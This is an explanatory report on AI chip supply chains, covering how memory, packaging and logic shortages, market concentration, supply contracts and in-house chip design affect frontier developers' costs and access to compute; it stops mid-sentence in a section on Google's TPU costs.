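# Whether AI developers controlling their own chip design and fabrication would change the pace and concentration of frontier AI progress

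## How AI chips are made and how much of the process a developer can control

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, chiefly multiplying very large grids of numbers. AI companies use huge numbers of these chips, first to train a model and then to answer users' requests (inference). The computing capacity used for research, training and inference is usually called compute, and it is a very large expense for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini's article on the company's stock-market prospectus, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

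Frontier developers without a cloud business mostly rent their computing capacity. One firm designs the chips, another fabricates them, a few supply the memory, and others assemble and house the servers. Some developers have started to take over some of these steps. Google and Amazon design their own chips, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to, and SpaceX and Tesla plan to build a factory in Texas. A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive steps of production instead of buying from suppliers. Whether vertical integration would speed up frontier AI or concentrate it in fewer companies depends a good deal on the details of these steps.

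### From architecture to data center

A chip begins as an architecture, a plan for how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory will sit close to them and how data will move between the two. Nvidia and AMD design architectures for graphics processing units (GPUs), which are merchant chips, sold to any buyer. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are in-house chips, designed by or for the company that will use them, although both companies also rent them out. An in-house architecture can be designed for a narrower range of tasks than a merchant one. OpenAI (2026) planned its first chip, Jalapeño, solely for language model inference, around the memory traffic and serving patterns of its own systems.

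An architecture must go through physical design before it can be manufactured. Engineers use specialized software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), to translate it into circuits, place billions of transistors on the silicon, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive on time. Many developers hire a design partner for this stage, a firm that turns a customer's architecture into a manufacturable product. Broadcom is the main example and does this work for OpenAI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), lists Broadcom with Nvidia and AMD among the large chip designers because it designs chips jointly with companies such as Google. Physical design ends with the tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. An error found later is expensive because the factory then needs new masks,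 the plates that carry the circuit pattern.

The factory usually belongs to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips designed by others. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the most important, though Samsung also takes such orders. A foundry uses light to print circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest features need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce it. Workers then cut the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the leading AI chips use TSMC's 3 and 5 nanometer processes (the numbers are mainly names for generations of technology). Some dies on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. At a yield of 50 percent, each good die costs twice what it would if all of them worked. Carpinelli and colleagues count the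 know-how needed to reach an economic yield among the barriers that protect existing chipmakers, along with the tens of billions of dollars that a cutting-edge plant costs.

A logic die calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed beside the logic die. The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins logic dies and HBM stacks in one unit. TSMC, which calls its version CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), dominates this step too.

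Because these steps happen in order, a shortage at a late step can hold up the output of an earlier one. In Epoch AI's accounting, for example, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips still in production at the end of September 2025 had already used logic wafers but had not yet used any packaging capacity or memory, and they could not be used to train models until they had both.

Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards and fit the boards into racks with networking, power and cooling equipment. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro do this under their own brands, while Quanta and Foxconn build to order. OpenAI chose Celestica for Jalapeño. The racks go to a data center, usually owned by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies with the largest data-center fleets, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. A chip's total cost of ownership (TCO) is the full cost of buying,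 housing, powering and running it over its life. A chip with a low purchase price can still have a high TCO if it wastes electricity. Contracts often state the size of a fleet in gigawatts of power. Researchers comparing fleets of different chips prefer the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia's H100 GPUs from 2022.

### How few firms perform each step

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, put most of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) that competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squared market shares:

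HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here each s is one firm's market share as a fraction. If shares are in percent, the index is the sum of their squares. High-bandwidth memory, for example, has exactly three suppliers. Akimitsu gives the leader about 57 percent. If the other two hold 22 and 21 percent, a split chosen here to fit the published total, the squares are 3,249, 484 and 441, which add up to 4,174, the index in the paper. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader contributes more than three quarters of the score with a little over half the market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case 2.4. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

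| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software (EDA) | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest supplier) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | share only |
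| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | share only |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (top five) | share only |
| Wafer-fabrication equipment | 70% (top five) | share only |

*Market shares and concentration by step as of July 2026, from Akimitsu.*

Concentration rises steeply toward the suppliers of inputs. The last four rows have no index, but the AI chip row has a rough minimum, because a firm with 86 percent of the market contributes 7,396 points by itself. That share comes from analysts' estimates, which depend on whether they count chips made in-house and never sold. The 92 percent for Taiwan is the whole country's share, not one firm's. Akimitsu cites a 2021 study for it, so it is probably somewhat out of date now that new US plants have begun production.

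There is more reason to doubt the low score in the top row. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Chinese developers, whose models anyone can often download, drew about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. Akimitsu calls the score a proxy. A second measure in the paper, based on how many frontier models each organization released, is even lower, at around 490 for 2025, but it counts a minor release the same as the best model in the world. Neither number shows how many companies could train the next leading model.

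The index leaves out cost. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If memory made up 30 percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent rise in the price of memory would raise the chip's cost by about 3 percent. When an input's share is tiny, its price hardly matters, and the danger is that the supply stops. Akimitsu's extreme case is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from China.

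### Five levels of control

A developer has more control the further up this chain it reaches. At the lowest level it rents compute, as Anthropic does on a large scale. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini. Global Data Center Hub calculated in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start. Under its new program, Anthropic Direct, it will still lease compute, from partners that find the land and power and run the buildings.

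A developer that rents its chips can still influence the hardware. Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and has an option on later generations, and Amazon describes joint work between Anthropic and Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit. The main weakness of renting is dependence on the supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it, and Anthropic tells investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) finds that such overlapping roles are frequent and describes the industry as a network in which a company can be upstream of another in one relationship and downstream in another.

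A developer that owns its chips no longer has to rent them from another company, though it still pays the chip designer's profit margin. SpaceX owns large numbers of Nvidia GPUs and now rents out compute itself. Anthropic has agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from it through 2029.

A developer that designs its own chips avoids paying part of a merchant designer's margin and can fit the hardware to its models. But Google and Amazon, like Nvidia, still rely on an outside foundry to make their chips. Epoch AI's count of component use shows all three companies, along with AMD, drawing on the same supplies of TSMC wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. Google's and Amazon's partners also hold the stock of finished chips. Replacing an Nvidia GPU with a developer's own chip therefore changes who earns the design margin but does not increase the foundry's supply of wafers.

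The next level is to reserve factory capacity by paying in advance for, or committing to buy, a share of the output of a foundry, packager or memory maker. Outsiders can rarely tell who has done so, since the contracts are mostly private and a design partner may place the order for the developer. News of a deal with a manufacturer is weak evidence of reserved capacity. OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September 2026, as Ehsan noted in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (2026), but a partnership may not include a guaranteed volume.

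At the highest level of control, the developer owns the factory. The only attempt by a frontier developer's group is Terafab, a complex in Texas meant to secure compute for Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI (Yu, *Inside Terafab*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* puts the start of construction at the Austin site in April 2026. SpaceX expects chips in volume in 2028, according to the newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Even a developer that owns a leading-edge factory doesn't control the most concentrated step in the supply chain, because it still has to buy its EUV machines from ASML.

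Developers can skip some of these levels. OpenAI and Anthropic went from renting chips to designing them without first building up large fleets of their own. Anthropic did not confirm its chip team until August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. The table omits reserved capacity because the contracts are not public. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is SpaceX's AI business.

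| Developer | Level of control, December 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents; designs | First chip due in data centers by the end of 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic | Rents; has begun to design | Runs Claude on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips (The Next Web) |
| Google | Owns and designs | TPU in large-scale use |
| Amazon | Owns and designs | Trainium in large-scale use |
| Meta | Owns and designs | "Iris" chip planned for production in September 2026 (The Next Web) |
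| Microsoft | Owns and designs | Also rents compute to Anthropic (Forlini) |
| SpaceXAI | Owns; factory planned | Nvidia GPUs now, Terafab chips in volume from 2028 (Cape Fear Advisors) |

No company in the table fabricates its own AI chips today.

### Pace, concentration and how to test for them

Pace here means how fast the best models improve. It depends on compute and on algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Concentration means how few firms can build such models, not how current sales are divided. Either can change without the other. A cheaper chip that every developer can rent would raise the pace without changing concentration. If a developer outbids its rivals for a fixed supply of packaging, the frontier becomes more concentrated but the world's total compute doesn't grow.

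Economic theory gives a reason to expect gains from integration, which Akimitsu traces to a 1950 paper by the economist Joseph Spengler. When one monopolist supplies another, each adds its own markup, and the final price is higher than a single integrated firm would choose. Suppose that a chip costs 20 to make and that the number of chips buyers want is 100 minus the price. An integrated firm earns the most by charging 60 and selling 40 chips. If the firm is split in two, the upstream firm does best to charge 60, and the downstream firm then charges 80 and sells only 20. Integration therefore doubles output and lowers the price in this example, but only if the factory can make the extra 20 chips. If packaging or memory caps production at 20, removing a markup moves money between firms without increasing supply.

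The main worry, which also comes from theory, is foreclosure, where an integrated firm denies its rivals an input they need or raises its price. Google and Amazon could already do this to Anthropic, since they sell it compute and train competing models.

The value of controlling another step in the chip supply chain depends partly on whether capacity at that step is scarce. If capacity is plentiful, controlling it brings the developer no additional chips. The value also depends on how much the developer saves after paying for its own engineers, its design partner and its failures. Those savings depend on how much of the total cost of ownership is the supplier's margin, and on how many chips the developer can spread its fixed costs over.

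The effect of a developer's chip project also depends on when it delivers and whether rivals lose access to chips. A chip that arrives three years late competes with whatever Nvidia sells by then, and a developer that has to rent chips in the meantime gains no speed from the project. When one developer books capacity at TSMC, other buyers cannot use that capacity. A new working factory, however, adds chips to the world's total even if its owner keeps all of them, minus any production other chipmakers lose because the factory competes with them for ASML's machines and for memory.

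## Finding the component that limits supply, and reserving it

To make AI chips, a company needs logic dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and time on an advanced packaging line, all in fixed proportions. If it has too little of one, its surplus of the others sits in storage. The number of chips it can make in a year is therefore the smallest of three amounts:

chips = min(L ÷ a, M ÷ b, P ÷ c)

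L is the number of working logic dies it can get, M the number of memory stacks and P the number of packages. Each chip needs a dies, b stacks and c packages.

Suppose a developer has designed a chip with two logic dies and eight memory stacks in one package. Its suppliers have promised 400,000 dies, 800,000 stacks and 150,000 packages for the coming year. The dies are enough for 200,000 chips and the packages for 150,000, but the memory is enough for only 100,000, so the developer gets 100,000 chips. If it doubles its logic supply, by buying more wafers or by opening its own factory, it still gets 100,000 chips and has 600,000 spare dies instead of 200,000.

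| Change | Logic allows | Memory allows | Packaging allows | Chips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Twice the logic dies | 400 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Twice the memory | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Six memory stacks per chip | 200 | 133 | 150 | 133 |

*Invented example, in thousands of chips a year.*

Doubling the memory supply raises output by only 50%, because packaging then becomes the limit. A developer planning to grow has to know which component will run short next, as well as which is short today.

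Only a company that controls the chip's design can choose the option in the last row. By using six stacks of memory per chip, the developer can make a third more chips with the same memory supply. Its total computing capacity grows by less than a third, since each chip has less memory. Nvidia appears to have made a similar trade with Vera Rubin, its newest hardware. According to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026), Nvidia cut the system's memory bandwidth by 13 percent so that more of the memory makers' output would qualify. Control of the design can therefore bring extra chips during a shortage, but only if the new design uses less of the scarce component.

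### Packaging ran short first, then memory

*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates which component limited AI chip production in 2024 and 2025. It gives the share of the world's supply of each component used by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading US designers of AI chips.

The calculation, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, starts from the number of chips each company sold in a quarter, which the researchers mostly infer from revenue. Memory and packaging go into a chip about eight weeks before it ships, so they assign two thirds of that use to the quarter before the sale. They then add chips that a company had made but not sold, such as the roughly 700,000 H200 GPUs in Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025. Next they turn chips into components. For packaging the formula is:

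packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

With 16 packages on a wafer and a yield of 95 percent, for example, 100,000 chips take about 6,600 wafers. Finally, they divide by world supply, which they also have to estimate. TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 400,000 wafers at an assumed $20,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000, so the logic figures are probably close. The packaging figures are less certain because they are interpolated linearly between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity.

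The four companies used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of the year. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about 64 percent at the end of 2024, when Chinese buyers were stockpiling ahead of US export controls, to 97 percent a year later.

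These shares don't by themselves show a shortage. HBM and CoWoS have hardly any customers outside AI, so AI companies would take nearly all of both even if the factories had spare capacity. The suppliers' statements to customers and investors are better evidence. TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, and SK Hynix and Micron had no memory left to sell for 2025. Together, the statements and the shares make a good case that packaging limited supply until early 2025 and that memory did afterward.

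Epoch AI's estimates for packaging in 2025 range from 80 percent to over 90, mainly because they cover different months. The figure of over 90 percent, from the chart of all three components, covers packaging for chips shipped in 2025. TSMC did some of that work in late 2024, when capacity was tightest. The explorer's introduction gives 80 to 85 percent for the period after TSMC's expansion. The methodology gives about 87 percent for the full calendar year. Shifting that twelve-month period two months earlier, with the same quarterly figures, raises the estimate to about 89 percent. Different ways of counting unsold chips probably account for the rest of the gap.

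For leading-edge logic, the three estimates are close, at 10 to 12 percent. Makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest, and TSMC's factories were busy. But AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding those customers, so Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint. A company that outbids a phone maker for wafers adds to the world's supply of AI chips, if it also has memory for them. In the memory market of late 2025, AI chip companies had almost nobody left to outbid but each other. Nvidia did this most successfully, and its share of the world's HBM rose from 46 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025.

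The shortage also shows up in what the four companies spent.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Advanced packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

*Component spending by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon on AI chips, from Epoch AI.*

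Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of component cost in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The later figure could be as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent if every cost lies at an extreme. The share rose mainly because newer chips carry much more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its B300 has 288. Logic dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent of component cost, so a developer that fabricated its own would take over about an eighth of the component bill. It would still buy memory, the most expensive component, from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

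### All three components are short in late 2026

Leading-edge logic is no longer easy to get. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was short of 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging capacity, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest shares. Amazon's Annapurna Labs had won more 3-nanometer capacity after taping out more designs, so a company that designs its own chips can still increase its allocation. In May, Epoch AI had expected logic supply to tighten as Nvidia's Rubin chips moved to 3 nanometers, which Google's newest TPU and AMD's MI350 already used.

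TSMC told investors in October that it expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 (Park [박], 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it is impossible to tell whether the gap between supply and demand will widen or close in the longer run, because customers keep raising their requests while TSMC builds (Zheng [郑], 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高*). New 3-nanometer capacity will come slowly. TSMC's second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional plant in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028 (Zhang [张], *台积电法说会*, which includes a transcript of the call).

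Packaging is not plentiful either. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) still lists limited capacity as a drawback of CoWoS. Counterpoint sees an opening for EMIB, a competing Intel method already in commercial use, but doubts that Intel can challenge TSMC without a large partner, such as Google or a leading memory maker.

The memory shortage is the most severe of the three and looks likely to last longest. SK Hynix expects it to continue until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026). The company told investors that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship, Nexithon Technologies reported. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80 percent in the third quarter, compared with 59 percent at TSMC. SK Hynix's figure covers all its memory, not only HBM, but it suggests that buyers are paying more for scarcity in memory than in logic. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress,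 said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year", Manufacturing Dive reported. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent by the end of its fiscal year because of memory and other components, according to TrendForce.

If memory is still 63 percent of a chip's component cost, a 20 percent rise in memory prices increases that cost by almost 13 percent. Memory's share is probably higher by now. Designing a chip in-house doesn't lower the cost of its memory.

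Memory makers benefit when customers believe the shortage will last, because those customers are more likely to sign long contracts. Some headlines overstate how much supply is already committed. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix are sold out until 2029. For SK Hynix, that claim includes demand still under negotiation as well as signed contracts, which cover a little more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. A developer without a contract is therefore late but could still secure supply.

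The number of chips running is the smaller of the number delivered and the number that data centers can power. When TSMC plans new factories, it checks its customers' orders against data-center construction, power supply and finances, according to Park, and it has sent staff to the United States to look at the sites. It still finds more demand than it can meet. TSMC has an interest in calming investors, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on capacity this year and would suffer if customers could not install the chips. Its finding covers customers as a whole, so an individual developer may well still have chips waiting for a power connection. Delays in data-center construction are one reason investors fear a slowdown in AI spending, a fear that had helped to cut SK Hynix's share price to about half its mid-year peak, as Ganglani noted.

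### Paying for a place in the queue

Memory makers can't supply every customer in 2026, and they have mostly chosen those who commit early. By August, they had already allotted much of their 2027 output, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). Industry sources estimated that buyers typically got 60 to 70 percent of what they wanted. Some smaller companies did not know that suppliers made their decisions in July and August, and those that knew kept quiet to avoid sharing the supply. Both details appear in Bao's (鲍) *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”*, which draws on the same reporting.

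In the spring, large technology companies went beyond ordering early and offered to invest in production lines at SK Hynix that would serve only them, and to pay for EUV machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the talks and does not name the companies. SK Hynix was wary. It had plenty of cash and almost no spare capacity, and it feared that money from particular buyers would tie it to them and oblige it to sell at lower prices.

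The Korea Times also reports that memory makers and customers were discussing advance payments of 30 to 40 percent and a floor and ceiling for each year's price, in place of quarterly negotiations. SK Hynix announced five-year supply contracts in July (Money Today, 2026). About ten customers had signed by then, with purchase commitments and deposits, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*, and by October there were 14. Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory under multi-year contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in Faisal's *AI Ate the Memory Market* (2026).

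Frontier developers have also gone directly to memory makers. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to scale up production for Stargate, its data-center program, targeting 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. DRAM is the working memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. The companies signed letters of intent, which normally don't oblige anyone to buy or deliver. SK Hynix's five-year contracts are firmer, but the company has not said which customers signed them.

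Nvidia has reserved more supply than any developer of in-house chips is known to have reserved. Manufacturing Dive reported that its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to late July 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put them at $390 billion in November, more than three times its quarterly revenue. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027 and $87 billion in the following fiscal year, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by TrendForce, which leaves about $100 billion for later years. Memory was the main reason the commitments grew.

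Part of this money pays for new capacity. Nvidia announced in November that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which packaged chips sit, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the full addition planned for the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is also expanding packaging with Amkor and SPIL, which compete with TSMC at that step. Such a contract can relieve a shortage for Nvidia without taking supply from other buyers, at least if the supplier would not have expanded anyway.

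Such commitments are dangerous if demand falls. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia orders components more than a year ahead, often through prepaid contracts it cannot cancel, and warns shareholders that it could face excess inventory and penalties if customers pull back. Nvidia can bear this risk better than most developers because it sells to nearly all of them, so if one cancels, it can offer the chips to another. A developer that orders memory for a chip only it uses has no other customers to turn to, unless it rents out spare compute as Google and Amazon do. The same contract therefore carries more risk per chip for a small in-house program.

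### Whether a contract is as good as owning the plant

A company with a contract still depends on somebody else's factory, which economists study as the hold-up problem. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the classic account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), and Oliver Williamson developed a closely related theory over the 1970s and 1980s. Both start from investments that are worth much more with one trading partner than with any other. Once a company has made such an investment, its partner can demand a better price because the company has no equally good alternative.

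Suppose a memory maker is considering a production line for a special type of memory that only one developer's chips can use fully. The line would cost $5 billion to build and $2 billion to run over its life, and the developer promises to pay $8 billion for the output. Other customers would pay only $4 billion. Once the line is built, the developer can break its promise and offer $4.1 billion. The memory maker would still do better to accept than to sell elsewhere, but it would lose $2.9 billion on the project. Klein and colleagues call the $4 billion difference between the promised price and the next-best offer the appropriable quasi-rent, meaning the amount that one side can extract from the other after the investment. A memory maker that expects this to happen will refuse to build the line.

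One remedy is common ownership, since a company gains nothing by forcing worse terms on its own plant. Another is a deposit, a kind of pledge that Williamson compared to a hostage handed over to make a promise believable. If the developer pays 40 percent of the $8 billion in advance and then walks away, the memory maker keeps $3.2 billion and sells the output for $4 billion. The total of $7.2 billion just covers its costs of $7 billion. With a deposit of 30 percent, it would get only $6.4 billion and lose money. The terms that memory makers and customers discussed in 2026 fall in this range, though the real figures behind them are unknown.

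The developer is also at risk if it designs a chip around one supplier's memory. Switching to another supplier may require a redesign and months of testing, so the current one can raise its price when the contract comes up for renewal. In late 2026, developers bear most of this risk. A memory maker with requests for twice its output can easily resell a canceled order, so a buyer gains little by threatening to leave. The same is true of TSMC. According to supply-chain sources in Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026), the main message of its October earnings call was its growing assertiveness toward customers.

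A long contract secures supply about as well as ownership if the product is standard, both sides can easily check the volume and price, and breaking the contract would be unprofitable. Standard HBM meets the first two conditions reasonably well, since three companies make it to common specifications and many chips can use it. Under Williamson's theory, a developer then has little reason to own a memory factory. It has more reason to own one as memory becomes more specialized. The Investor reported that SK Hynix's new contracts include joint development of future generations. A developer that helps design its own memory will find it harder to switch suppliers.

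The third condition depends on the market. If a contract fixes the price at 100 and other buyers later offer 250, the supplier gains 150 on every unit it diverts, and only a penalty above 150 per unit will stop it. In a glut, the buyer can gain by breaking the contract and buying elsewhere for less. A price band absorbs ordinary changes, but once the market price leaves the band, one side would be better off without the contract. Memory has a long history of booms and busts, and chip executives and investors were still asking in May how suppliers could keep customers from canceling. SK Hynix signed its five-year contracts during a shortage, and they have not yet been through a fall in prices.

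Even a well-enforced contract can fail to deliver chips. If a supplier's yield collapses, the customer may receive compensation, but it can't buy the memory it needs to train a model when no other supplier has any to sell. New generations of memory also arrive before the contracts expire. SK Hynix began mass shipments of HBM4 in the second quarter of 2026 and had already sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E. A five-year agreement must therefore cover products that do not exist yet, with prices and volumes the parties will have to negotiate later. Williamson's argument for ownership rests largely on such gaps, because an owner can simply decide matters that two separate companies would have to negotiate.

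The historical evidence for that well-known argument is disputed. Klein and colleagues' main example was General Motors, which signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body for closed car bodies in 1919 and bought the rest of the company in 1926. In their account, Fisher exploited a price formula based on its costs after demand grew unexpectedly. Ronald Coase reexamined the records and argued in a 2000 paper that Fisher had not done this, and other economists who studied the case around the same time agreed that hold-up did not explain the purchase. The theory may still be right, but the case gives a developer little reason to think that long contracts usually break down.

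A developer with its own logic factory avoids being overcharged by a supplier of logic wafers, but the makers of memory and EUV machines can charge it more once they know its expensive plant depends on them. The developer may not run the factory itself. TSMC is discussing cooperation with Terafab, and Wei told investors that TSMC would have to operate any plant involved, according to Zhang. On those terms, SpaceX and Tesla could own the building and machines and still depend on a contract with TSMC for the chips.

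## Calculating what an in-house chip design saves

A developer that designs its own chip avoids most of the merchant designer's margin, but it has to do the designer's work itself or pay someone else to do it. It probably also gets worse terms than Nvidia from the suppliers of wafers, packaging and memory. The best public evidence on how much this saves comes from Google's TPU, which has been in production for a decade.

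### How the margins stack up

A gross margin is the share of a product's price left over after the cost of making it. A company with a gross margin of m charges:

price = cost ÷ (1 − m)

A 50 percent margin therefore makes the price twice the seller's cost, and a 75 percent margin, which Nvidia has earned recently, makes it four times the cost. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including the processors, switches, memory and cables around the GPUs. Google's design partner, Broadcom, also earns a high margin, but mainly on the TPU itself. Broadcom does not publish its margin on custom AI chips, so the example below assumes 50 percent.

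| Per chip | Nvidia GPU | Own design with a partner | Own design, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip components | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rest of the system | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Designer's or partner's margin | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Hardware price | 400 | 160 | 100 |
| Data center, power and staff | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Owner's total | 600 | 360 | 300 |
| Renter's total | 750 | 450 | 375 |

*Invented example. Nvidia's margin is 75 percent of the system price, the partner's 50 percent of the chip price and the cloud provider's 20 percent of the rent.*

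In this example, an in-house design cuts the hardware price by 60 percent but the TCO by only 40 percent, because the building and the electricity cost the same whoever designed the chip. The developer also has to pay its own engineers out of the saving, a cost the table leaves out, just as Nvidia pays its chip designers and programmers out of its 300.

Dropping the design partner would save another 60, if the developer could do the physical design equally well. Google has not tried this. Broadcom will develop future generations of the TPU under a long-term agreement, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Google has brought in MediaTek for one version of its eighth-generation chip, which gives it a second partner to bargain with.

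A cloud provider that charges a percentage margin applies it to all its costs, including Nvidia's profit. At a 20 percent margin, each dollar of Nvidia's profit costs a renter $1.25. A developer that rents GPUs could therefore save 150 in this example by buying them, without designing a chip.

A developer that designs its own chips still pays the profit margins of the foundry and the memory makers, which are included in component costs. SK Hynix's operating margin is 80 percent and TSMC's is 59 percent. Their gross margins are higher, because operating margins also deduct research and overheads. If memory is 63 percent of component cost, as it was at the end of 2025, and HBM has the same operating margin as SK Hynix's other memory, then about half of what a developer spends on chip components is the memory maker's profit.

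Higher memory prices also reduce the percentage that an in-house design saves. Suppose that components and the rest of the system cost 120 instead of 100, and that Nvidia passes on the extra 20 without a markup. Nvidia then charges 420, and its gross margin drops to 71 percent, close to what it expects by the end of its fiscal year. If Broadcom does the same, the in-house system costs 180. The saving is still 240, but it falls from 60 to 57 percent of the hardware price.

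Stacked margins also reduce the number of chips sold, a problem economists call double marginalization. In the earlier example, where a chip costs 20 to make and buyers want 100 minus the price, the upstream firm earns 800 and the downstream firm 400. If the upstream firm instead sells at cost and charges a fixed fee, the downstream firm will set a price of 60, sell 40 chips and earn 1,600 before the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both firms better off, and output is the same as if they had merged. A well-designed contract can therefore remove the second markup without vertical integration.

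### What a TPU costs Google and its customers

Most public cost comparisons come from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research and cost models to investors. Patel and colleagues, who work there, write that paying clients learned of the rise in TPU orders months before it became public. The full cost breakdowns are also available only to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The estimates therefore deserve some caution, although few others are as detailed.

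In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, cost Google about 44 percent less per chip to own and run than Nvidia's GB200. Ironwood's peak computing speed and memory bandwidth were about 10 percent lower. An outside customer renting Ironwood from Google could pay up to 30 percent less than the cost of a GB200, and 41 percent less than the cost of the newer GB300. Even at this low price, which Patel and colleagues assumed for a favored customer, Google keeps part of the saving, because the customer pays 70 percent of a GB200's cost and Google pays 56 percent, so the customer pays a quarter more than Google does.

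An hour on a chip is worth only as much as the work the chip does in it. Developers measure this by utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Patel and colleagues took 30 percent as typical for Nvidia GPUs in training. At the price they estimated for Anthropic, a TPU needs only 19 percent utilization to match a GB300 on cost, and the saving at any other level is:

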